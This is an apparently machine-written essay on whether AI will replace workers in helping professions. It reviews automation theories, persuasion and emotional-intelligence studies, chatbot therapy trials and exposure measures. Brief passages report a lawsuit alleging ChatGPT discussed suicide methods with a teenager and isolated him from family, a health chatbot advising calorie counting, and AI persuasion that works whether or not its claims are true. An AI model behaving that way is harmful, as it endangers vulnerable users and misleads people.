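# Will AI replace human workers? The argument that professions solving people's problems are less exposed to automation

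## What the argument says and which jobs it covers

Economists, company executives and politicians disagree about which jobs artificial intelligence (AI) will take over. A common view is that people will keep the jobs that involve helping others, such as nursing, teaching, therapy, social work and legal advice (called "the helping professions" here). Some who hold this view think that machines do such work badly. Others think that patients and clients will want a human being even where a machine would do as well, and many add that a richer society will buy more help of this kind.

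The debate also tends to treat three separate questions as one: whether AI can do much of a job, whether the number of people in the job falls, and whether the job pays well. Looking after frail old people, for example, may be hard to automate and in growing demand, and still pay badly.

### One social worker's week

A task is one unit of work, such as writing a case note or calming a patient, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Take an imaginary social worker in child protection who works forty hours a week. She spends 14 hours writing case notes and court reports, 6 finding services for families and filling in applications, 8 on home visits, 4 with parents or children in a crisis, 5 in meetings with schools and police, and 3 driving. (These hours are an illustration, not survey data.)

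Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Suppose AI can help this social worker only with the notes and the applications. Those are two of her six tasks, so her exposure is one third. But they take up 20 of her 40 hours, so measured by time it is one half. Researchers who publish exposure scores have to make choices such as whether to count tasks or hours. None of their scores is a forecast of job loss, and hers would be the same whether her agency laid off half its staff or doubled it.

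Automation means that a machine does a task in place of a worker, as when software records a social worker's home visit, writes the note and files it. Augmentation means that a machine helps the worker do the task. For example, software might search eight years of a family's file and list every earlier injury, and the social worker then decides what to ask at the door. The same product can do either. Note-writing software augments a social worker's work while she reads and corrects each draft, but it automates part of that work once her manager tells her to stop reading the drafts.

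If the software cuts her note-writing from 14 hours a week to 4, and does the same for all 40 social workers in the agency, the agency needs 400 fewer hours of it each week, the equivalent of ten full-time jobs. This fall in demand for workers in the tasks that machines take over is called displacement. Displacement alone doesn't determine how many social workers the agency employs. It could serve the same number of families with 30 people. If it took on a third more families, it would need all 40 again, but whether it can do that depends on its budget and on how many families need a visit.

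The software also creates tasks that nobody had before. Someone has to check the drafts for invented details, and someone may have to explain to a court how an automatic record was made. Such tasks are called new work, as are whole occupations created by a technology or a rise in income. New work has mattered a good deal in the past. Three in five jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940, according to Tawil (2026) in *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

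### Where the slogan comes from

People who expect human work to last often quote the line "We won't run out of work until we run out of problems." Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, has used it in talks and in print, and he credits it to Nick Hanauer, an early investor in Amazon.

The idea appeared earlier in *Capitalism Redefined*, an article by Hanauer and Eric Beinhocker in the Winter 2014 issue of the journal *Democracy*. The article defined a society's prosperity as "the accumulation of solutions to human problems". Beinhocker had developed the thought experiment behind this definition in a previous book. In it, someone with the average American's disposable income, $38,001 in 2010, lives among the Yanomami, an isolated people of the Brazilian rainforest. This person would be by far the richest in the village but would have no antibiotics or air conditioning.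 On this view, a society's wealth is the range of problems it can solve for its members, and growth is the rate at which it finds new solutions.

Hanauer gave the same definition at a 2015 summit held by the news site GeekWire, but he also said that every technological innovation brings disruption and called it "stupid and shortsighted" to ignore the people who used to work in bookstores. That November, at O'Reilly's Next:Economy summit, O'Reilly asked him whether the fear of robots is founded in reality, according to Kevin Marks' live notes of the event, *Next Economy Notes*. Hanauer again pointed to the accumulation of solutions, and added that "the cooler the innovation the bigger the disruption".

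The sentence seems to have first appeared in print as "We won't run out of jobs till we run out of problems," in O'Reilly's *Technology and business as if people matter* (2016), a 29 June announcement of the next summit. The text of his talk for the White House Frontiers Conference in Pittsburgh, *What will AI make possible that's impossible today?* (2016), published on 20 October, has "work" instead of "jobs". He kept "work" in his 2017 book *WTF?*, a chapter of which is on O'Reilly Media's site. He argues there that a job is an artificial construct through which companies parcel out work, so work can need doing even when no company offers a job. The distinction is sensible, but Hanauer's choice of word is weak support for it, since O'Reilly's earliest version has "jobs".

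The problems O'Reilly lists are climate change, new infectious diseases, crumbling infrastructure, refugees, and an ageing population with fewer young workers to support it, so he was not thinking mainly of nurses and therapists. His answer is to augment people with technology. *Don't replace people. Augment them* (2016) presents his own eye surgery as the model. Machines mapped his corneas and a laser reshaped them more accurately than any unaided surgeon could. The surgeon clamped his eye open, held his head, lifted a flap of tissue and later smoothed it back, and told him in a reassuring voice to keep looking at the red light. His keynote in New York that September, *Why we'll never run out of jobs* (2016), made the same case for using technology to help people do what was previously impossible.

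O'Reilly treats the helping professions separately in his book, as a "caring economy" of teachers, doctors, nurses, eldercare assistants, babysitters, hairdressers and massage therapists. He expects people with more money to spend more on such services. He is much less sure about the wages, and asks why society expects people to do such valuable work for little or no pay.

### Two readings of "solving human problems"

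Hanauer and Beinhocker mean the phrase very broadly. Their own example of a humble solution is a crunchier potato chip, and they count every item in a large store as the answer to some problem or other. On this reading the worker on the potato chip line solves human problems, and so do the truck driver who delivers the chips and the cashier who sells them. Almost any job that somebody will pay for qualifies. The phrase then picks out no group of jobs that AI might spare. The definition also concerns solutions and not the people who produce them, so a fully automatic chip factory adds just as much to prosperity as one with a thousand employees. (Whether unsolved problems guarantee anyone paid work is a further question.)

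The narrow reading covers only jobs whose product is help with a particular person's problem. A rough test is whether the product would be just as useful to the next customer. A bag of chips would be, but an hour of therapy about one man's divorce would be of no use to the next client.

Nursing clearly fits the definition, because dressing a wound or noticing that a patient has stopped eating helps one particular patient. This is true even if records take up a good part of the shift. Therapy fits even more clearly, because the conversation is the whole service. But chatbots also offer conversation, so clearly fitting the definition doesn't guarantee that a job is safe from automation.

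It is harder to say whether the argument covers plumbers. A leak is one household's problem and may upset the people who live there, but the household pays for a dry floor, which the neighbours would want too. Most people would say the argument does not cover plumbers, and if plumbers keep their jobs, it will be because robots cannot work in tight spaces such as behind a boiler. Tawil similarly thinks construction workers are safe for the immediate future because it is difficult to put AI into robots.

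The argument covers only part of the work of financial advisers and priests. An adviser who recommends a mix of funds is selling something close to a standard product, since the same mix would suit thousands of clients of the same age and income. But persuading a frightened client not to sell everything in a crash is help in the narrow sense. So is a priest's visit to a widow, but not a sermon to the whole congregation. Confession is a different case because, in Catholic teaching, only an ordained priest can give absolution, however well a machine might listen.

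Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, pass the test on their product because a reading of one patient's scan is useless to the next patient. But they are a less typical case because they often never meet the patient and send the report to another doctor. Patients can hardly insist on human contact they never had, although a hospital or a regulator may require a human to sign the report.

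The other two cases are problems for the argument. A customer service agent deals with one caller's lost parcel or double charge, and that help is all the agent produces, so the job fits the narrow reading about as well as nursing does. Yet Tawil reports that even many people who expect AI to spread slowly think customer service jobs are likely to decline significantly within fifteen years. Requiring a longer relationship or higher stakes would exclude the agent, but that looks like narrowing the definition to the jobs one already believed safe. Judges present the opposite problem. A judge's ruling concerns two particular parties, but one of them will lose, and a judge who sets out to help either side is a bad judge. Judges therefore fall outside the helping professions, yet Tawil names them alongside therapists among the workers who will likely be safe for now.

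If customer service agents look vulnerable to automation even though they help people, and judges look safe even though they don't, then helping people cannot be what protects a job. Some other feature of the helping professions must protect them, and the argument needs premises about machines, about clients and the law, and about demand.

### The argument in four premises

Put in its strongest general form, the argument runs as follows.

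1. Machines take over tasks unevenly, so that some parts of a job go early and others late or never.
2. Machines do the tasks at the centre of helping badly.
3. Where machines do those tasks well, clients or the law still require a human.
4. As other things get cheaper, demand for this kind of help grows.

Therefore the helping professions are less exposed to AI than other work, and they can employ a great many people.

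Few people dispute that machines take over some tasks before others. O'Reilly's essay on augmentation starts from an article by three McKinsey consultants, Michael Chui, James Manyika and Mehdi Miremadi, who expected automation to eliminate very few occupations entirely within a decade but to affect parts of almost all of them. The social worker's notes, for example, would be automated well before the home visits.

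The claim about ability (premise 2) and the claim about insistence on a human (premise 3) can each be true without the other. If a chatbot matched good therapists on every measure of recovery, premise 2 would fail for therapy, but clients might still refuse to confide in a machine. No robot can yet fix a leaking pipe, but few householders would object to one that could. The argument needs only one of the two claims to hold for any given task. If both fail, as they may for a call about a lost parcel, the argument gives no reason to think the task is protected from automation.

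Every improvement in AI makes it harder to claim that machines help badly. But the insistence on a human depends on habits, prices and rules, such as licensing in medicine, law and finance, and a better model changes none of these directly. It may change them indirectly. Some people want a human because they assume the machine is worse, and their preference could fade once it isn't. Others want a human however good the machine is. A survey that asks people whether they would rather see a human doctor doesn't separate these groups.

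A job's exposure depends on what AI could do, not on whether clients insist on a human. If a chatbot could do a therapist's work but every client refused to use it, the job would be highly exposed even though the therapist stayed fully employed. Client preferences and legal requirements are therefore reasons to think helping jobs will survive, but not reasons to think AI cannot do them.

Demand would grow (premise 4) because households could afford more help. If AI makes software, insurance and groceries cheaper, people will have money left over, and the group Tawil calls the excited expect them to spend much of it on therapists, trainers, teachers and the like. Cheaper help may also bring in buyers who could not afford it before. The economist David Autor, whom Tawil quotes, calls demand for healthcare and education "almost limitless". The case is weaker for legal advice, as Tawil doubts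 that firms would become twice as litigious if lawyers cost half as much.

The conclusion combines two claims, that helping jobs are safer than other jobs and that there will be enough of them for everyone who needs work. Suppose that a fifth of all workers are in the helping professions and that AI halves employment everywhere else. Two fifths of the workforce would then be looking for new jobs, and the helping professions would have to triple in size to employ them all. Social work could be the safest occupation and still have room for only a fraction of the applicants. Tawil observes that it is also unclear whether people who lose their jobs to AI would be well placed to move into social or physical work. A former financial analyst would need years of training to become a nurse and might still not be good at the job.

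Neither claim is about pay. In O'Reilly Media's *Don't Replace People, Augment Them*, another chapter of *WTF?*, O'Reilly also treats pay separately. He asks first whether the new kinds of work can replace the mass employment of the factories, and then whether they can pay well enough. If millions of displaced workers applied for care jobs at once, employment in care could rise while wages fell.

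### The alarmed, the patient and the excited

Tawil sorts the wider debate about AI and jobs into three camps. The alarmed, such as Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expect AI to substitute for much white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. Amodei has warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The patient, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades, because AI systems are unreliable and organisations are slow to restructure around a new tool. The excited expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. Some, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, trust the market to bring this about, while Autor thinks it is possible if institutions steer the technology well.

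The belief that the helping professions are safe is shared across the camps. The excited base it on growing demand, while patient writers supply most of the doubts about what machines can do. Even the alarmed, as Tawil describes their case, accept that physical and social tasks will be disrupted less, at least until AI improves enough to do them too. They disagree with the argument about whether there will be enough work, and Tawil quotes the economist Daniel Susskind's fear that "there might not be enough demand to provide employment for everyone who wants it".

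## Whether machines can do the work of helping people

For a long time, a respectable economic theory supported the claim that machines help people badly (premise 2). It classed most of what nurses, therapists, teachers and lawyers do as work that computers could not take over, but that classification depended on how programmers wrote software at the time.

### Tasks that nobody can write rules for

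Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, divided work into routine and nonroutine tasks. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules written in advance. Their first example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Routine in this sense doesn't mean dull or easy. Most adults find driving through city traffic easy, but they counted it as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules for it.

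The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". An experienced nurse may see from the doorway that a patient is worse than yesterday, but she could not write instructions that would let a stranger see it too, so a programmer could not code the rule she uses. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox.

Autor and colleagues put medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading and managing people among the nonroutine tasks, and they expected computers to make the people who do them more productive. A lawyer with a better search tool, for example, does better research. They expected computers to replace people in record-keeping, calculation and "repetitive customer service". This partly explains why a call centre agent looks more vulnerable than a nurse. Both help one person at a time, but a call about a lost parcel mostly follows a script. They put physical work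 that needs adaptation, such as cleaning and truck driving, in a separate group that they expected computers neither to replace nor to help much. Most of a home aide's work would belong there.

"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" tested its theory by matching US government descriptions of what each job involves to employment data from 1960 to 1998. With the 1960 average for each kind of work set at the 50th percentile, nonroutine interactive work, such as managing people, had risen to the 62nd percentile by 1998, while routine information work had fallen to the 44th. The shifts were concentrated in the industries that adopted computers fastest, so the theory described the first decades of office computing well. The paper left open whether it would hold later. It said that nonroutine thinking tasks did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computers, and noted that engineers were working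 on software that recognises patterns.

Pattern recognition avoids Polanyi's paradox because programmers don't have to write rules. They give a system many examples, and it adjusts itself until its output matches them. Nobody can state the rules of good translation, but the United Nations publishes documents that people have translated into six languages, and Google could use those to measure and improve its translation software. People still know more than they can tell, as Polanyi said, but this no longer protects a task from automation once enough recorded examples exist.

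### Frey and Osborne's bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, started from this change. They argued that, given enough data, engineers could already automate almost any task, routine or not, unless it required an ability that machines lacked. They called these missing abilities engineering bottlenecks, and settled on three after a workshop with engineers at Oxford.

- **Perception and manipulation.** Robots had trouble picking out objects in a cluttered room, handling irregular shapes and recovering after they dropped something. Private homes were especially difficult. Hospitals and warehouses, with their wide, flat floors, were easier.
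- **Creative intelligence.** Software could easily produce something new. The obstacle was stating clearly enough what makes a new thing good.
- **Social intelligence.** This covers negotiation, persuasion and care. Software struggled to recognise emotions as they happened and struggled even more to respond sensibly. Chat programs could not pass for human even in typed conversation, as the judges of an annual contest, the Loebner Prize, kept finding.

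Frey and Osborne then measured the bottlenecks with nine ratings from O\*NET, a database built for the US Department of Labor that rates occupations on the abilities they require. The nine include finger dexterity, originality, persuasion, and "assisting and caring for others". With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about, using 1 if machines could do all of the tasks and 0 if not. They trained a statistical model to predict these labels from the ratings, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. They classed occupations above 70% as high risk, and these accounted for 47% of US employment. Another 19% of employment was at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

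The 47% became famous as a forecast of job losses, which it was not. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automatable in "perhaps a decade or two", and they made no estimate of how many would actually go. Their figures for helping jobs, and for a few jobs near them, look like this:

| Occupation | Probability that machines could do the whole job |
|---|---|
| Mental health and substance abuse social workers | 0.3% |
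| Physicians and surgeons | 0.4% |
| Elementary school teachers | 0.4% |
| Registered nurses | 0.9% |
| Marriage and family therapists | 1.4% |
| Lawyers | 3.5% |
| Home health aides | 39% |
| Judges | 40% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% |
| Personal care aides | 74% |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 94% |

The top of this table is weaker evidence than it looks. Physicians, registered nurses, marriage and family therapists and lawyers were among the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne had marked themselves, and they marked all four 0, so the model's results for those jobs repeat their own judgements. They checked the model by training it on half of the marked occupations and having it predict the other half. It scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This shows that their judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right.

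The figures are also for whole jobs. Frey and Osborne expected tutoring software to adapt to each student, but they still estimated only a 0.4% chance that elementary teachers' jobs would be automated, because tutoring is only one of the things a teacher does.

Their work is useful now because they gave testable reasons. They argued that a therapist was safe from automation because software could not read people, persuade them, or hold a typed conversation.

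### One reply or one conversation

Of the skills used in helping people, reading them is the easiest to test in an exam. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six AI models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, averaged 81% on five standard tests. People averaged 56% in the studies that first validated the tests.

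One test question describes a colleague who has just lost his job and starts to cry while telling you about it, ten minutes before your next meeting. The test-taker picks one of five responses, and theories of conflict management determine the correct one. So the tests measure whether people know what a considerate colleague would do, but cannot measure whether they would do it with the meeting about to start.

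The models were also compared mostly with students and online workers rather than therapists or nurses, which was not a demanding comparison. The question lists are on the web, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. But memorization can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people found them about as difficult as the originals.

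Schlegel and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of answers to patients' questions on an online forum. Raters scored the answers from ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, well above the physicians' answers for both quality and empathy. This bears on the claim that empathy is what sets doctors apart, but each answer was a single written reply to a stranger, and nobody had to examine a patient or follow up later.

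Tests on longer pieces of professional work give a similar result. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark that Tawil describes, consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written and graded by professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience. A task takes seven hours on average. On a subset of 220 tasks, the graders preferred the work of GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, or called it a tie, 83% of the time. These tasks are much longer than exam questions, but each still ends in something a worker hands in. The score is therefore relevant to the court reports of the imaginary social worker in child protection, but not to whether a mother will open the door to her.

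Persuasion is a harder test, because another person has to change their mind. It is one of Frey and Osborne's nine ratings and a large part of helping people. A nurse persuades a patient to keep taking insulin, and a lawyer persuades a furious client to settle. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with a human or an AI that argued for it. A control group chatted about a topic unrelated to politics.

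AI systems shifted people's ratings by about 13 points more than the control chat did, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary online workers, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 7.2 for the winners of a persuasion tournament. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, reached 8.3 on topics they had chosen themselves and researched for about eight paid hours. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and look up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The debaters improved to 9.7, a gain that could have been due to chance, and were still about four points behind the AI.

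In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to send 54. An AI limited to human reply length and speed had no lead over the coached debaters. Across all the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much it persuaded people, and whether the claims were true made little difference.

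I don't expect that advantage to carry over to therapy, where a client who says one sentence about her father does not want a 300-word reply.

Even a tie is striking, since software in 2013 could not keep up a typed conversation. In most of their conversations, the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and the AI still led by 6 points in these. In the donation experiment, people also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers.

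### Weeks of therapy by chatbot

Therapy trials come closer to the work of helping people, because they last for weeks and measure whether people get better. Most test chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question anxious or hopeless thoughts and change the habits that go with them.

*Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a 2025 review of 14 studies, reports short-term improvements in depression and mixed results for anxiety. In the first randomized trial of a mental health chatbot, college students used Woebot for two weeks, and their depression scores fell further than those of students who received only information. The difference was about 0.44 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a moderate effect. Anxiety did not differ between the groups.

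*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a larger meta-analysis from November 2026, found similar results. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations more than the control condition did. Across eight studies of anxiety, the difference was close to zero.

These results show that a chatbot can help with depression. They don't show that it can replace a therapist, because the chatbot was compared only with a leaflet. That would require a trial comparing the chatbot with a human therapist.

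Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, did so in Sweden. They assigned 263 adults with social anxiety at random to six groups. Five groups worked through the same nine-week online course, and the sixth waited. In four of the five, participants also received written feedback on their exercises about once a week. Half of these participants got feedback from a human, in most cases a psychology student in the final semester of clinical training. The other half got feedback that an OpenAI model had drafted. (The researchers told some participants the wrong source, to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of expectations.)

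Scores on a 68-point scale of social anxiety fell from about 40 to the twenties in both groups. At the end, the AI group scored 1.15 points worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, the researchers decided to call the AI no worse than the humans only if they could rule out a gap of more than 3.32 points, but they could not rule out one as large as 5.91. They recruited only 263 of the 480 participants they had planned for, and barely more than half of those who received feedback completed the final questionnaire. The trial found no clear difference between AI and human feedback, but it was too small to show that there is none.

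The fifth group makes the result harder to interpret. This self-help group took the course with no feedback and improved about as much as the others who took it, and all of them did far better than the people who waited. The course may have produced most of the improvement, with the weekly comments adding little, whichever source they came from. If so, the trial compared two kinds of feedback that both made little difference. The self-help group had 44 people, of whom 20 finished, so Hlynsson and colleagues could not rule out a modest benefit from feedback.

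Each week the participants also rated their alliance, meaning their sense of a bond with whoever wrote the feedback and of agreement about goals. The ratings did not differ detectably between the AI and the humans, which is relevant to the idea that healing depends on a human bond. A stronger alliance predicted lower anxiety later on, though that link was small and exploratory.

A machine could take over part of a therapist's work without copying everything the therapist does. Autor and colleagues made the same point about cash machines, which took over much of bank tellers' work even though they could not make conversation with customers.

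### Months of responsibility for a client

In the Swedish trial, a licensed psychologist read every AI message before it went out and never changed one, which suggests the model did well. But a person was still responsible for each patient, and the researchers had excluded people at significant risk of suicide.

Most of the work of being responsible for a client can't be done in a single reply. A child protection social worker may visit a family for eight months before deciding whether to ask a court to remove a child. She has to notice that the older boy has stopped talking, remember that the father's account was different in March, and go to the house when nobody answers the phone. If she is wrong, she has to explain herself to a judge. None of the trials or benchmarks above measures anything like this. The emotional intelligence tests and the medical forum measure single answers, GDPval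 measures single pieces of work, and the persuasion experiments measure conversations with a median length of ten to fourteen minutes. The Swedish trial lasted nine weeks, but with one message a week.

The persuasion experiments also give a reason not to assume that a good conversation has a lasting effect. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. In the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But helpers often have to make a change last by coming back to it week after week, and one conversation is a poor guide to whether humans or AI would do that better.

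The worst reports also involve long use. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old in California sued OpenAI over his suicide. According to their complaint, he had confided in ChatGPT for months, and it had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, but in the month of the lawsuit it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable over long exchanges. Chatbots built for health care have failed as well. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after users reported that it had recommended counting calories and losing weight.

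We can't tell from cases like these how often chatbots do harm, or whether they do more harm than human therapists or than no help at all. In the Swedish trial, participants reported an average of 4.4 negative effects with AI feedback and 3.7 with human feedback, which was not a significant difference. The most common were increased anxiety and unpleasant feelings. But only 88 people received the AI's feedback, and so small a trial would almost certainly miss a rare disaster, especially after screening out the people most likely to suffer one.

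People in the persuasion experiments could hardly tell when their partner was making false claims. A client who has talked to the same persuasive chatbot every night for half a year, with nobody else reading the conversation, would have trouble noticing that its advice had gone wrong.

The evidence against premise 2 is strong for single replies and single conversations, and moderate for short, structured courses of therapy. There is very little evidence in either direction for long-term responsibility. The lack of trials doesn't show that machines would fail at it, so it supports the helping professions less than it seems to.

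### The helping or the hands

Nurses and home aides touch people, which none of these tests involves. In Frey and Osborne's model, this kind of physical work gave jobs little protection from automation. Low-risk jobs had average ratings of 22 for manual dexterity and 48 for assisting and caring for others, while high-risk jobs averaged 36 and 34. Frey and Osborne expected robots to get better at physical work gradually, and they expected jobs that depend on social and creative intelligence to be automated last. On that view, nurses are safe because they help people, but personal care aides, with an estimated 74% probability of automation, are at risk even though their work is physical.

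Nearly the opposite has happened. Software could not manage typed conversation in 2013, but that is now what it does best, and physical work has been slower to automate.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, re-examines the bottlenecks to automation and concludes that the gap between robots and people is narrowing. It describes a four-legged robot that tracks and returns shots in badminton, and Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics that can walk, grasp objects, keep its balance while reaching, and recover after dropping something, all without separate training for each task. The reports on both robots date from 2025, and the abilities they describe bear directly on weaknesses that Frey and Osborne had listed.

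Neither robot was looking after anybody, though. Atlas can drop a box and try again, but an aide helping an 85-year-old out of the bath has to get it right the first time. The person may also be frightened or embarrassed, or may suddenly grab the towel rail. When Frey and Osborne wrote, hospital robots carried food, prescriptions and samples, and home robots vacuumed, mopped and mowed the lawn. Such machines save staff some walking and cleaning, but they don't wash, dress or lift patients.

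The difference between text and physical care probably has a lot to do with the available examples. Models can learn from the enormous number of conversations people have written down, including advice, consolation and argument. Hardly anyone has recorded how hard to hold an old man's elbow as he stands up. Polanyi's paradox therefore still makes an aide's physical work harder to automate than a therapist's conversation, at least until robot makers collect that kind of data on a large scale.

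Engineers can also change a robot's environment instead of improving the robot. Amazon's warehouse robots navigated by bar-code stickers on the floor, so they did not have to recognise their surroundings. A new nursing home could have wide doors, level floors and lifting equipment in every room, and robots might become useful there long before they could cope with a cramped flat full of rugs. But changing the building would not make the residents any less varied or unpredictable.

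A rough way to apply this to a particular job is to ask how much of it a person could do through a text chat. A therapist could do nearly all of it, and many already see clients online. A lawyer could give most advice that way but could not appear in court. A nurse on a telephone advice line could do most of the job, a nurse on a surgical ward very little, and a home aide almost nothing. A primary school teacher could explain fractions by text but could not supervise a class of twenty-five seven-year-olds.

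By this measure, premise 2 is now weakest for professions that consist entirely of conversation, which people tend to name first when they say AI cannot replace human warmth. If therapists and legal advisers keep their work, it will be because clients or the law insist on a human, or because long-term responsibility for a client turns out to be much harder to automate than a good conversation. Premise 2 is strongest for home aides, whom Frey and Osborne rated far more replaceable than therapists.

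## How exposure is measured and where the helping professions stand

Asking how much of a job could be done in a text chat gives only a first guess at its exposure. Economists make the same kind of judgement for each task in nearly every US occupation, then average the results into a score. The scoring method matters because some helping jobs look safe on one score and highly exposed on another.

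### From a list of tasks to a score

Most scores start from O\*NET, the Department of Labor database from which Frey and Osborne took their nine ratings. It has 18,796 task entries for 923 occupations. For each task, a rater judges whether AI could cut the time it takes by at least half without making the result worse. Some raters are people, but many are now language models.

The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, which used both human experts and GPT-4 as raters. A task counts as 1 if a language model alone could save enough time on it, usually as one half if the model would need extra software, such as a link to a hospital's records, and as 0 if AI couldn't save enough time either way. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

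A job's exposure score depends partly on how much credit the measure gives to tasks that a language model can speed up only with added software. Suppose a job has ten tasks that take equal time, and a language model speeds up four directly, two only with added software, and four not at all. The job scores 0.4 if the two software-dependent tasks count for nothing, 0.5 if they get the usual half credit, and 0.6 if they count in full.

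That choice greatly changes headline figures for how many workers are exposed. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated the 2023 GPT-4 scores with different credit for the middle group, then counted the Americans in occupations that scored above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no credit, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. They call the credit "a choice that no data can settle", since it concerns how much software that nobody has built yet should count today.

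Researchers also have to decide whether to count tasks or hours. Suppose a language model could help the imaginary social worker with applications only after someone connected it to her agency's systems. Counting applications as half exposed would lower her exposure from 0.33 to 0.25 if researchers count tasks, and from 0.50 to 0.43 if they count hours.

The question about halving the time works well for paperwork but badly for conversation. Nobody can usefully halve an hour of therapy. A chatbot could take over the whole hour, but then the answer depends on whether the result is as good, which people disagree about. Mouchel and colleagues also told their raters to score tasks that mainly require someone's presence as 0, so a rater who pictures two people in a room would give a therapy session 0, while one who pictures a text chat might give it 1.

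### The five sources behind the government's categories

In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes official job counts and projections, sorted occupations into four levels of exposure to AI. BLS combined five existing measures and did no rating of its own, according to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

Three of them estimate what AI could do. Felten, Raj and Seamans asked online survey workers how closely ten applications of AI relate to the abilities that jobs require. Their data are from 2020, before ChatGPT. Eloundou and colleagues produced the ratings described above. Eisfeldt, Schubert, Taska and Zhang used nearly the same test but had an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, do the rating.

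The other two measures draw on conversations that people have actually had with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, match conversations with the company's model, Claude, to O\*NET tasks. A task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the sample, about 0.0025% of traffic, and if the 2023 ratings gave it at least half credit. Its score is then

0.5 + 0.5 × (the share of that use in which Claude does the task rather than assisting).

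A task scores 0.5 if people only ever do it with Claude's help and 1 if they always hand it over. In the ten-task job, six tasks have enough credit to qualify. If people often use Claude for three of the six, as a helper on two and as a replacement on the third, the job scores (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 10, or 0.2, compared with 0.5 under the ratings. Most real scores are below 0.2. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports an average of 0.08 across occupations and a maximum of 0.73.

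This method probably understates the exposure of helping jobs, for two reasons. First, Anthropic counts only work-related use, so a man who tells Claude about his divorce adds nothing to the score for therapists, though this is the kind of use most likely to take clients away from them. Second, if GPT-4 rated a counselling task in 2023 as one AI could not help with, the task's score stays at zero however much people later use AI for it.

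Tomlinson and colleagues at Microsoft match conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot, to broad work activities that many occupations share. They then score each occupation by its activities, adjusting for how often Copilot succeeded and requiring that it handled at least a moderate part of the activity. Because the activities are broad, a conversation in which Copilot explains inflation to someone who is just curious could raise the score of economics teachers.

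BLS points out that neither company observes whether people in a given occupation used AI on the job. Surveys of workers come closer to measuring this. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) presents two indexes built from survey data and describes AI use at work as "widespread but shallow".

### From ranks to categories

The five measures use different scales, so BLS converted each into ranks. An occupation's rank is the share of occupations that score below it on the same measure. For 75 occupations, at least one source had no score, so BLS estimated the missing rank from the others. BLS then took the median of the three ranks for what AI could do and, separately, the median of the two ranks for observed use. A clustering algorithm used these two medians to group the 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The technology news site TechInformed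 reports that the very high group holds 206 occupations.

Medians can hide disagreement between measures. Suppose an occupation outranks 80% of the others on Felten's measure, 55% on Eloundou's and 40% on Eisfeldt's, and 20% on Anthropic's and 70% on Microsoft's. The median is 55% for the first three and 45% for the last two, which suggests that the job is near the middle, although the five rankings range from 20% to 80%.

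BLS says its exposure categories are not forecasts of employment, wages or productivity, and that they don't separate automation from augmentation. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top category, but BLS projects that by 2035 employment will shrink by 5% for the first and grow by nearly 4% for the second. The measures also treat the tasks in a job as independent, though tasks often depend on one another.

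Two other limits matter more for the helping professions. First, the categories are relative, so if AI became twice as useful in every occupation, all of them could stay in the same category. Second, the three theoretical sources are based on AI as it stood in mid-2023 at the latest. Those models were much weaker than the ones that have since beaten professional canvassers at persuasion, so a low rating for a counselling task in these data reflects software that few people would choose to use today.

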